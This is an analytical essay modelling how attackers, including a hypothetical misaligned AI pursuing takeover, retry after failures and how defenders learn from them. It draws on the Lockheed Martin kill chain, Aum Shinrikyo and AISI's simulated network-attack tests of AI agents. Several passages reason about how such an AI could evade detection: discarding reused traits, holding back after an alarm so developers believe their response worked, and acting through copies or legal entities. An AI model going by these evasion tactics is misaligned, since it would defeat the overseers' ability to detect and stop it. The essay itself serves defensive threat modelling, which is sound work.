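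Language models show the same slowdown when researchers give them many tries at each problem in a set. The chance of failing every try at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average across the set falls much more slowly if enough of the problems are nearly impossible, because those remain after the easier ones are solved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) both derive a power law in which the share of problems still unsolved after k tries is roughly proportional to 1/kᵃ, where a depends on how common the nearly impossible problems are. When a is 1, doubling the number of tries only halves the share left unsolved.

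Some failures make the next try more likely to work. A thief trying every code on a padlock, for example, eliminates one with each failure. Ling and colleagues prove that when each route has a single control and failure never lowers the chance of success, the attacker's best strategy is to choose one route and stay on it. When failure never raises the chance and all attempts take equally long, he should always attack the control he is most likely to defeat on the next attempt. In their example, he starts with a control he has a 0.8 chance of defeating. When he fails, that chance drops to 0.6, so he switches to another control where it is 0.7. An AI that learns a lot from its mistakes might therefore do better to persist where a human attacker would move on.

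### Methods that fail for the same reason

An AI that is locked out of one method can recover by switching to another. The AI with p = 0.1 and h = 0.01 at each of five stages has a 0.0014 probability of completing the plan if it is locked out after three tries per stage. If it has ten unrelated methods per stage, with three tries for each, it gets up to thirty tries per stage and the probability rises to 0.53.

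Switching methods helps less when the methods can fail for the same reason. Suppose an attacker has five methods that each work 20% of the time. If they succeed or fail independently, at least one works 67% of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of an obstacle that defeats every method, such as a target with no network connection, and that without the obstacle each method independently works 40% of the time. Each method still works 20% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one of the five works falls to 46%. If all five fail, there is a 93% chance that the obstacle is present, and a sixth method like the others has only a 3% chance of working.

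The Gittins result has the same weakness. In the model of Tan and colleagues, the attacker learns nothing about the other controls from failing at one, so each control can have its own score. When failures share a cause, one failure should make the attacker rate several options lower, and the proof no longer applies.

Some evidence suggests that AI attackers fail in related ways. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) compares several AI agent designs on 30 web-hacking exercises. The best solved 19, and all levelled off at the same point and failed on the same kinds of weakness, whatever their design or underlying model, so switching agents would have helped little with the remaining exercises. But some of the obstacles were missing tools, such as a way to display web pages, and adding them could remove a cause of failure for all the agents at once.

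Asking a different model for help may not give an AI an independent method either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from attacking a computer, but the finding suggests that copies of an AI and closely related models give it fewer separate chances than their number implies.

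To choose a good substitute, an attacker needs to know why the last method failed, which can be hard to tell. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a simulated task that required it to find a value, complete other steps and then use the value. In many runs that looked like failures of memory, the model had never found the value. Switching to a better way of remembering would not have helped in those runs. A message clarifying which services used which protocol raised the share of runs that found the value to 95.4%, from 65.5% with an uninformative message of the same length. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same message had the opposite effect.

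Knowing when to switch is also a skill. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that AI agents commit to a line of attack too early because they can't estimate whether it will take 3 steps or 30. An experienced human tester knows to try something else after five exploits have failed. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker knows his chances at every control. An earlier paper, *Towards Modelling Adaptive Attacker's Behaviour* (Krautsevich, Martinelli and Yautsiukhin, 2013), models an attacker who is uncertain about the system and tries other paths when he can't complete his first choice. For a poorly informed attacker, the Gittins strategy is better read as an upper limit on how well he could do than as a prediction of what he will do.

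### What each repetition costs

So far we have assumed that every attempt of a given kind costs the same. *The Cost of Repetition* (Fruböse and Hetzel, 2026) lets the cost change with the number of times an attacker has tried. One pattern it uses comes from manufacturing, where each doubling of output typically cuts the cost of a unit by 10% to 25%. If each doubling of attempts cuts the cost of an attempt by 20%, the tenth attempt costs about half as much as the first, and a budget that would have paid for ten attempts at the original price pays for eighteen.

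That could matter a lot to an AI with limited resources. At p = 0.1 and h = 0.01, raising the limit from ten tries per stage to eighteen increases its chance of completing five stages from 10% to 32%. Software can require even fewer resources, because malicious code takes almost none to run again after its first use, and copies of an AI that shared their findings would have to learn each lesson only once.

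Attacks can also cost more each time they are repeated. An attacker may use up equipment that is hard to replace, and Fruböse and Hetzel suggest that the risk of being caught may grow with each attack. Rising costs give an attacker a reason to switch even when nothing has failed. In Fruböse and Hetzel's example, one path has a low cost at first, but the cost rises steadily, and an attacker who follows it six times before moving to another does better than one who keeps to either. The cost curves come from economics rather than from records of real attacks, so the example shows that switching can help, but not that it typically does.

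An attacker's costs change most when he can reuse the access he gains. Fruböse and Hetzel apply their method to a security analysis of Germany's electronic patient record, which put an outside attacker's chance of reading a record at 59% through the patient's own access and 24% through a doctor's practice. The patient looks like the easier target for a single record, but one stolen professional card and its password open the records of everyone at the practice, about 1,300 people. Under the costs that Fruböse and Hetzel assume for illustration, the practice soon becomes a much better target.

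This advantage lasts only while the card works. If the practice notices the theft after forty records and cancels the card, the attacker has to pay for another one, and the staff may now be more careful. Fruböse and Hetzel leave lost access, repaired flaws and defenders' reactions out of their model and assume that every attack succeeds. Their falling cost curves therefore apply to an attacker whose earlier attempts, including the failed ones, have not led anyone to change the defences.

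## The intrusion kill chain: how defenders learn from failed attempts

Defenders can study a failed attempt and use what they learn against the next one. A well-known account of how to do this comes from Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer and an obvious target for computer spies. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) explains how the company's security team dealt with well-funded groups that spend years trying to break into the same organisations.

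### Seven phases

Their model is called the intrusion kill chain. The US military uses "kill chain" for the steps of striking a target, because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Here the attacker is the intruder, who has to get through seven phases:

1. reconnaissance: choose targets and research them
2. weaponization: hide malicious code in an ordinary-looking file
3. delivery: get the file to the target, for example by email
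4. exploitation: get the code to run, usually through a software flaw
5. installation: add a program that keeps the way in open
6. command and control: connect that program to a server the intruder controls
7. actions on objectives: do what the intruder came to do, which is usually to steal data

An attacker must complete all seven stages of the kill chain, so Hutchins and colleagues say that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They conclude that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

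This is true of a single intrusion. An intruder with a 0.5 chance of passing each phase has only a 1 in 128 chance of passing all seven. But if he starts again after every failure, with the same odds each time, he has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Hutchins and colleagues know that these groups keep coming back, so they propose that defenders learn from each attempt. Suppose defenders learn enough from each failure to cut the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth. The intruder's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts then falls from 54% to under 8%, and further attempts add almost nothing to it.

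The one-tenth figure is invented, but the paper explains why defenders should learn from failed attempts. Intruders reuse tools and servers because replacing them for every attempt would cost too much, so each failure can reveal traits that will appear in later attempts. The paper calls these traits indicators.

### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's main evidence is a series of three emails. On March 3, 2009, Lockheed Martin's team detected one with a suspicious attachment. It appeared to come from a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and went to five people, all of whom had received similar emails before. The attachment used a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that Adobe had announced in February but did not fix until March 10. It would have installed a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an intruder remote access. The team stopped the attack and analyzed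 the attachment.

A second email went to different recipients the next day, this time about a missile defence conference. The team was able to block it because the sender's address and almost everything inside the attachment were the same as before. But the sender had connected to the webmail service from a new internet address, which the analysts noted.

The third email, on March 23, looked unrelated, with a new sender, new recipients and a subject line about celebrities without make-up. The attached PowerPoint file used a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. Microsoft publicly acknowledged the flaw ten days later and fixed it on May 12. The team still identified and blocked the email because it was sent from the same internet address as the March 4 email and carried the same backdoor as both earlier emails.

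In this table, a repeated letter means that the attacker reused something:

| | March 3 | March 4 | March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients and subject | A | B | C |
| Sender's email address | A | A | B |
| Internet address used to send it | A | B | B |
| Software flaw | A | A | B |
| Encryption key | A | A | B |
| Encryption method | A | A | A |
| Installer, backdoor and control server | A | A | A |

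The internet address first appeared in an email that the team blocked. If they had deleted that email without studying it, they would have had one less way to recognise the next one. SANS's *Security Intelligence*, an earlier account of the method by a member of the team, gives another reason to study failed attacks. Defenders can search their old records for a new indicator and may find an earlier attack that succeeded.

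The three emails are weak evidence of how often the method works. Lockheed Martin's own staff chose the case to illustrate it, and they don't say how many attempts they missed. The first two failures also didn't end the campaign. The team learned from them and made the attacker's later attempts less likely to succeed, which is different from detection being likely to end the campaign.

### An alarm that changes the odds

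A noticed failure can help the defender a great deal even if the campaign continues. Suppose an AI must pass five stages, and each attempt has three possible results:

- with probability 0.1, it succeeds
- with probability 0.05, it fails and raises an alarm
- with probability 0.85, it fails and nobody notices

The AI can retry any number of times until the first alarm. The defenders then tighten security, so the AI gets one more try at its current stage and one try at each later stage.

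Let Uₙ be its chance of completing n remaining stages if it hasn't yet raised an alarm. After an alarm, that chance is 0.1ⁿ. As before, unnoticed failures don't affect the result. A success is twice as likely as an alarm to come first, which gives

Uₙ = ⅔ × Uₙ₋₁ + ⅓ × 0.1ⁿ

With U₀ = 1, the AI's chance of completing one stage is 0.70, falling to 0.47 for two, 0.31 for three, 0.21 for four and 0.14 for all five. If alarms changed nothing, it would almost certainly complete all five eventually.

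With five stages, the AI's chance of succeeding is 0.139, of which 0.132 comes from campaigns that never raise an alarm. After an alarm, the AI succeeds less than 1% of the time. The campaigns that succeed without an alarm contain about 28 unnoticed failures on average.

Better detection would therefore help these defenders more than a harsher response. Ending the campaign at the first alarm would only lower the AI's chance of success from 0.139 to 0.132, while doubling the chance of an alarm to 0.1 per attempt would lower it to 0.035.

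Weaker responses give quite different results:

| What happens after an alarm | AI's chance of completing five stages |
|---|---|
| The campaign ends | 0.13 |
| One try at each remaining stage | 0.14 |
| Three tries at each | 0.16 |
| Ten tries at each | 0.34 |
| One try at each, but defenders ignore half of all alarms | 0.34 |
| One try at each, after 10 more attempts at the old odds | 0.23 |
| One try at each, after 50 more attempts at the old odds | 0.79 |
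| Nothing changes | almost 1 |

Allowing the attacker three tries instead of one makes little difference, but defenders who respond slowly can lose most of their advantage. How quickly they must respond depends on how fast the attacker works. A human group might need months to make fifty attempts, while an AI attacking computers might need only hours.

### From a failure to a better defence

An alarm helps this much only if somebody recognises the failure as an attack and links it to the rest of the campaign. The defenders must then respond before the next attempt, and their response must cover whatever the attacker will reuse.

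Even experienced defenders can have trouble recognizing an intruder. In 2011 an intruder entered Lockheed Martin's network with the valid login of a business partner. "We almost missed it," the company's director of cybersecurity said, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). His team first took the intruder for a new employee. They became suspicious when the account began to collect data unrelated to its owner's work, and he said they stopped the intruder before any information was lost. By then the intruder was already trying to take data, so the defenders had little room for a mistake.

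Linking attempts takes judgement, because two attackers may share a tool and one attacker may use several. SANS's *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns*, also from Lockheed Martin's team, says there is no objective threshold for linking them. The team found that a good sign of a single campaign was three or more attempts sharing fairly unusual, hard-to-change traits across several phases. The best test is whether the traits predict later attacks.

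A single shared trait can suggest that attacks are linked. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company, connected a recent attack with several earlier ones because the attackers had used the same account at Cloudflare, an internet services company. The shared account does not prove that the same people carried out the attacks.

Defenders must also respond in time. In March 2009, the defenders had one day between the first email and the second. They had almost three weeks before the third, but by then the attacker had replaced most of what they had learned to look for. A filter that checked only for the sender's address and the PDF flaw would have missed the third email.

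For this reason, defenders try to detect traits that an attacker finds hard to change. Anyone can invent a new sender address in seconds, but finding another mail server that will forward strangers' messages takes longer. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) builds on David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks what defenders can detect by how hard it is for attackers to change, with methods and habits near the top.

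### An attacker who changes nearly everything

Suppose an attack has six reused parts, and each has an independent 30% chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 88%. If the attacker replaces one part, even with a very good new exploit, the chance falls only to 83%. With one reused part left it is 30%, and with none the defenders have to detect the attack without help from earlier failures. Bejtlich's point about detection applies to this reuse. One familiar sign is enough to start a response, so the attacker has to change almost everything at once.

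In 2020, hackers working for a government hid a backdoor in software from SolarWinds, a company whose customers include many large organisations. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) reports that, on the networks that interested them, the hackers then prepared a separate version of their second tool for each machine, with its own file name, folder, settings and control server. Microsoft calls this an "incredible effort" that other attackers don't normally make. Its purpose was to stop a victim who found one infected machine from finding the rest, or from warning other victims what to look for.

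The hackers also tried to make a detected failure survivable. They ran the second tool in a way that hid its connection to the SolarWinds backdoor, apparently hoping to keep the backdoor if defenders found the tool. They distributed the backdoor in late March 2020, and nobody exposed the campaign until that December.

The attackers still left some repeated traits. Many function names in their tools began with the same two letters, and all the identification numbers began with the same digit. They also installed the tools between 8am and 5pm Greenwich time. Microsoft's analysts found these patterns by comparing samples after the campaign was discovered, so the patterns helped the analysts trace it but didn't lead to its discovery.

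AI is making some kinds of change easier for attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malicious programs that use a language model to rewrite or disguise their code, though it says such uses are often experimental. The operators of one Android program can switch it to a new control server while it is running, so defenders can't remove it just by blocking the old one. But AI can also leave traces. In one case, the model had added comments marking certain blocks of code as unused, which helped analysts identify them as decoys.

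A misaligned AI could probably replace its files and servers more easily than the SolarWinds hackers did. Its habits might be harder to change, especially if its copies share training and tend to choose similar methods. It would still need computers to run on.

If the attacker changes all its old traits, defenders who look only for those traits gain nothing from an alarm. The AI in the five-stage example is then once again almost certain to succeed, as long as it has the resources to make the changes. The figure of 0.14 in that example holds only if the defenders' response limits every later attempt, including those that look different. Defenders might cancel all passwords or disconnect part of a network. These measures don't depend on recognising the attacker again, but they also lock out legitimate users.

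### When a response is worth its cost

Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, works out when a costly response that may fail is still worthwhile. In the model, a computer system is operating normally, under attack or breached, and the defender always knows which. In each time period, the defender can wait, defend or reset the system. Defending costs less than resetting but only sometimes stops an attack. A reset always stops an attack in progress but may fail after a breach.

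The defender should always wait when the system is normal and reset it after a breach. His best action during an attack depends on the numbers. Let a be the chance that an attack begins in a normal period, f the chance per period that an attack becomes a breach if he does nothing, and d the chance per period that defending stops the attack.

Suppose a is 1%, f is 10% and a reset always works. A defender who waits suffers a breach every 111 periods on average, while one who defends with d = 50% suffers one every 1,121 periods. But if a is 50%, so that attacks begin in half of all normal periods, the same defence only raises the average from 13 periods to 43, because a new attack soon replaces each one the defender stops.

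If an attack also does no harm until it becomes a breach, defending beats waiting when the cost of defending for one period, as a share of the cost of a reset, is below

df(1 + a)/(a + f(1 + a))

This limit is 45% for rare attacks and 12% for frequent ones. Even a perfect defence against the frequent attacks would not be worth using if it cost more than 23% as much as a reset. An organisation that can recover reliably may therefore do better to let some attacks proceed.

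The answer changes if recovery is unreliable. When the chance that a reset repairs a breach is below f/(f + a), resetting at the first sign of attack is better than waiting, whatever the costs. When attacks are rare, that threshold is 91%. If a breach would be catastrophic and recovery is uncertain, an immediate reset is also better than defending. A completed takeover would be such a breach, because the people who would need to undo it would no longer be in control. The model therefore supports a drastic response to the first recognised attempt, such as shutting down every copy of the AI, even at a high cost.

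That conclusion assumes perfect detection. Real defenders would face false alarms, and if they shut everything down at each one, they might soon stop responding to alarms or lose permission to shut things down. Kreidl discusses imperfect detectors only as an extension. A journal rejected the original version of the paper in 2010 because its reviewers thought the model was too simple to have much practical use, and he describes the version he posted in 2025 as essentially unreviewed.

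The model also leaves out defenders' ability to learn from failed attacks, which Lockheed Martin's team relied on most. In the model, after a successful defence, the next attack is just as likely to begin and to succeed as the last one. This probably makes the model undervalue responses that reveal an attacker's tools.

The model's attacker doesn't learn either, so the model's estimate of how much responses help may be too high. Kreidl points out that a strategic attacker might hold back when it expects monitoring to be most intense. If an AI held back after an alarm, its developers would see the attempts stop and could easily conclude that their response had worked.

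## Aum Shinrikyo: failed attacks that brought no effective response

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo carried out biological and chemical attacks for five years before the police moved against it in force. Most of these attacks failed, and the failures did the group very little harm. The group lasted this long even though physical attacks should be harder to hide than attacks on a computer network, since they require buildings, materials and people, and neighbours may notice a smell.

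*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, gives the fullest account of these attacks. It draws on interviews with former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. A revised edition appeared in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012). The researchers warn that their informants forgot some things and got others wrong, and the head of the biological programme did not speak to them.

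### Before the weapons

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga school in Tokyo. Its founder, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, predicted a worldwide catastrophe that only his followers would survive. By the end of 1989 he had about 4,000 followers.

The group's leaders had already committed murder. In September 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and they secretly burned his body to protect the group's reputation. A few months later they strangled his friend, who knew about the cover-up and wanted to leave. In November 1989 members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum recruits, together with his wife and baby son. Someone found an Aum badge in the family's home, but the police took 16 days to visit the group, and by then Asahara had left for Germany. The murders remained unsolved until 1995.

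Three months before the Sakamoto murders, the Tokyo authorities recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and some legal protection from the state. They first refused, but gave in after members sent protest letters, demonstrated and threatened to sue. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 other members stood for parliament. He won 1,783 votes out of about 500,000, decided the public was not worth saving, and ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon.

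### Five years of attacks

In the first half of 1990, the group released what it hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the group noticed. Meanwhile, Asahara urged his followers to escape a coming disaster by attending a seminar on a distant island. About 1,000 people came, and many took vows as monks or nuns.

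That autumn the police arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently. Attacks on six sites had not revealed Aum's weapons programme, and the police didn't know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek reports a former member's recollection that the leaders took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

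In June 1993 the group released anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters. About 100 people complained of the fumes, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack, nearly two years later. Other biological attacks around that time, including one on a subway station, also hurt nobody.

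Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for these failures is that Aum never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. If so, no number of retries could have worked. Asahara concluded instead that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. The group was already working on chemical weapons, which gradually replaced the biological ones even though Aum had misunderstood why those failed.

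On June 27, 1994, Aum members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto. Their targets were three judges who were about to rule in a land fraud case against the group. All three fell ill and the court postponed its decision, so the attack served its purpose. The gas also killed nearby residents. The local police "went with the lone-wolf theory" (The Japan Times, 2014) and suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had been the first to call for help. Another early theory was that he had accidentally made the gas while mixing weedkiller, which turned out to be physically impossible.

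Less than two weeks later, a strong smell spread from Aum's compound near Mount Fuji and reportedly killed plants nearby. The police left after the group refused to let them in. According to the Senate subcommittee, Aum seems to have been worried enough to destroy the vehicle it had used in Matsumoto, which may have left it with a less effective method for its next attack.

Several people gave warnings. Hirata (2001), a lawyer in a group that opposes Aum, recounts that lawyers took their concerns to the police in Kanagawa in September 1994. In January 1995 the American analyst Kyle Olson argued that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal, and predicted that they would strike the Tokyo subway next.

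Aum released sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo on March 20, 1995. Its leaders had learned that the police planned to search the group's premises for a man it had kidnapped and killed, and they hoped the attack would disrupt the investigation.

Casualty figures differ between sources. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, and 8 dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto. Its injury figure for Tokyo includes only people who received compensation payments. Other counts put the number injured in Matsumoto above 500.

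### Where the response broke down

The authorities missed their chances for different reasons:

| Event | Did anyone notice? | Did the authorities see it as an attack? | Did they link it to Aum? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, six sites | No | No | No | Nothing |
| June 1993, Tokyo headquarters | Yes, about 100 people complained | No | Yes, as the source of a smell | Took samples but did not test them |
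| Other biological attacks around 1993 | Apparently not | No | No | Nothing |
| June 1994, Matsumoto | Yes | Some thought it might be an accident | Not at first | Investigated an innocent man |
| July 1994, smell at the compound | Yes | No, and it was probably a leak | Yes | Left when Aum refused them entry |
| March 1995, Tokyo subway | Yes | Yes | Yes, within days | Carried out over 500 raids |

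The 1993 case is probably the worst of these. Lockheed Martin's analysts learned a great deal by analysing emails that had done no harm. The Tokyo police had samples from a failed attack and knew which building they came from. A test might have shown only a harmless strain, but the religious group would still have had trouble explaining why it was spraying anthrax bacteria over its neighbours.

After Matsumoto, the problem was largely delay. National police officials began to look at Aum but didn't search its premises for nearly nine months. "I still wonder if we could not have decided sooner on the search," Takashi Kakimi, who led the investigation, said in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* discusses the book he later wrote on the subject. By the time the police were ready, Aum knew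 they were coming, and an attacker who expects a response can attack sooner because of it.

The police finally responded on a large scale. Between March 23 and September 4, 1995, they raided about 300 places and arrested 398 members, including nearly all the leaders. They caught Asahara on May 16. Even so, the Senate subcommittee lists further attacks after the raids began. On May 5 somebody left a chemical device in a busy Tokyo station, and a letter bomb maimed an official on the day of Asahara's arrest. On July 4 people found four more chemical devices in station toilets, but none of the devices worked.

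### What the group kept and what it lost

After each failed attack, Aum kept almost everything it needed to try again, including its legal status and its leaders, about a dozen of whom carried out the attacks themselves. Its membership in Japan grew to about 10,000 by 1995, and it controlled about two dozen properties there. The election had cost about $7 million and one of Sakamoto's killers had run off with another $1.5 million, but the Los Angeles Times (2001) puts the group's assets at more than $1 billion.

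Aum's main setbacks came when it thought the police were close. It had to dismantle its facilities in 1990 and it destroyed the Matsumoto vehicle in 1994, though the police had not found a weapon on either occasion. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes the study's description of the police as "remarkably lax", but also reports that their occasional actions made Aum shelve its weapons programmes several times.

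Aum's scares did not end the campaign, but they used up time and equipment that could have gone into further attempts. The Estonian models do not account for this kind of loss. The scares also worked against the police, who saw no sign of the dismantled weapons programme and so had no reason to watch for its return. This resembles Kreidl's case of an attacker that holds back when it expects to be watched.

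Unpunished crimes, including failed attacks, also give an attacker evidence that the chance of being caught is small. Bleek says the lack of consequences made Aum bolder and suggests that a firm response to its early crimes might have made the later ones less likely. That seems plausible, but it is hard to prove from one group whose leader also believed he was fighting a worldwide conspiracy.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

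Aum's attacks left bad smells, complaints and physical samples, and the police still did not work out what was going on. This is evidence against relying on visibility to stop a misaligned AI once it has to act in the physical world. An AI that needed laboratories or factories might be just as visible as Aum and just as poorly understood.

In other ways, Aum had it easier than an AI would. Aum could turn the police away at the gate, whereas a developer can read its AI's records and shut the system down without a court's permission. The developer's advantage would shrink if the AI worked through companies or people with legal rights of their own. The idea of a religious group with nerve gas was also so odd in 1994 that the police in Matsumoto looked for culprits elsewhere, while people who monitor AI systems at least know that misbehaviour is possible.

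An AI might have less trouble with accomplices than Aum did. Aum's leaders had to worry about members who knew too much. They murdered one, and another fled with the group's money and demanded payment for his silence. According to Danzig and colleagues, keeping the weapons work within a small circle made it easier to hide but cut the group off from skills it needed. An AI that could run many copies of itself might get more skilled labour without recruiting strangers, though the copies might not keep its secrets.

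The difference in speed between an AI and Aum is harder to judge. Computer attacks can be very fast, but buildings and equipment take time to replace, whoever owns them. An AI that abandoned them to avoid detection might lose as much time as Aum did in 1990.

### The campaigns nobody writes about

Aum is famous because it killed people, so it is a poor guide to how often similar groups fail without being stopped.

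Danzig and colleagues count six biological targets and eleven chemical ones before the subway attack. The number of separate attempts is less clear, because the group attacked six sites with biological weapons in 1990 alone and made more biological attacks later. Suppose for simplicity that it made 17 attempts, each with the same chance h of getting the group stopped. If researchers had picked Aum at random in 1989 and followed it from then on, they could have concluded that h was probably below 16%, because at any higher value a group would have less than a 5% chance of surviving 17 attempts.

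But Aum was not selected at random. If 100 such groups each faced a 15% chance of being stopped at each attempt, about six would survive 17 attempts. Historians would write about those six, and the police would look ineffective even though they had stopped the other 94. Danzig has compared the danger from violent cults to Russian roulette, in which one chamber turns out to be loaded. Estimating that danger requires counting the groups that did no harm as well.

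Researchers have tried to include foiled plots in their data on jihadist terrorism. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. A summary of the same project, START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks*, reports that the authorities wholly or partly foiled 82% of the American plots. Most of those foiled plots involved surveillance or informants at an early stage. Hegghammer and Ketchley's *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* finds that common methods can give different results depending on whether foiled plots are included, so leaving them out can also mislead researchers about the causes of terrorism.

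The 82% figure is the share of whole plots that the authorities disrupted, often before the plotters had tried anything. It is a useful correction to the impression that Aum leaves, but it differs from h because it doesn't show what happens to a group after a failed attempt. The nearest figures in the START summary cover 16 cases in which the plotters' plans went wrong. Six failed completely, three partly succeeded, and in seven the authorities also stepped in to foil the plot. Sixteen cases are too few to support a general rate, and the summary doesn't report whether any of the plotters who failed tried again. Informants may also have found these plots easier to join than Aum's inner circle.

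Even a careful count of terrorist plots can include only those that somebody discovers. Before Danzig's team began its interviews, investigators had apparently never questioned Aum's key members in detail about the biological programme. If the group had broken up quietly in 1991, its 1990 attacks might not appear in any record of terrorism, either as failures or as plots that police foiled.

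## AI agents on a 32-step simulated network attack

Controlled tests avoid the selection problem in the Aum case because researchers can record every failure as well as every success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built one such test, "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company's computer network. It tests AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. An agent must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the whole network, so every step is a required stage.

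### The network and the runs

The network has four sections and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, where AISI has left weaknesses for it to find. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents learned whether they had completed the task but got no feedback on partial progress. If the record of a run grew too long for the model to hold, the model replaced the older parts with a summary.

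The network had no security staff or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alert. The stopping chance h was therefore zero throughout, and only the token budget limited retries.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, came next, averaging 16 steps and finishing no runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

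Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%, so luck could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on AISI's other simulated network, which the earlier version never completed.

### What 3 in 10 implies about each step

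If the steps were independent and the agent had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% chance of success per step to finish 3 runs in 10, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. To finish 6 in 10, it would need 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks.

The average number of steps completed gives a rough check on the one-try reading, in which a run ends at its first failure. Under that reading, an agent with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would average about 18 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, compared with an expected 12. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a 95.3% chance per step. An agent with that chance would finish about 22% of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none, which would happen by luck about 9% of the time.

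With so few runs, neither gap is large enough to be conclusive. Both would make sense if most steps were fairly easy for agents and a few hard ones stopped most runs. Later results also fit this explanation. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the model could have stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain a long plan.

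The difference matters for takeover estimates that count stages. If one hard step accounts for nearly all the failures, adding ten easy steps to the network would leave the success rate near 30%, but if all the steps are equally hard, adding ten more of the same difficulty would lower it to 21%.

A bigger problem with the 96.3% figure is that agents could retry. An agent with a 28% chance of success on each try and ten independent tries at every step would also pass each step 96.3% of the time and finish 3 runs in 10. On average, each finished run would contain about 100 tries, about 70 of them failures. With one try per step, the same agent would have practically no chance of completing all 32. AISI's step counts don't distinguish this agent from one that nearly always succeeds on the first try.

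### Do agents recover from their mistakes?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, has proposed a simple rule for how agents fail on long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggests that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its risk of failure is the same for every minute of work, measured by how long a human would need. If it completes half of all tasks of length T, its chance of completing a task of length t is

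(½)^(t/T)

Ord reasons that each step in a task could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps. By this rule, the earlier Mythos Preview, which finished a 20-hour task in 3 of 10 attempts, has a half-life of 11.5 hours. The newer version finished in 6 of 10, which gives it a half-life of 27 hours. For 80% reliability, the task has to be about a third as long as the half-life, which means under 4 hours for the earlier version and about 9 hours for the newer one.

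Recovery complicates this, because an agent can pass a step it first got wrong if it notices and corrects the mistake. Ord's data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR's researchers read failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat an action that had already failed.

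Models still repeat failed answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem, but stopped a run when three answers in a row were essentially the same. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, 31% of runs ended this way even though the models had information showing that their answers were wrong. Only 0.3% ran out of tokens. The models in the stopped runs had plenty of retries left but were no longer producing new answers, so a larger budget would not have helped much.

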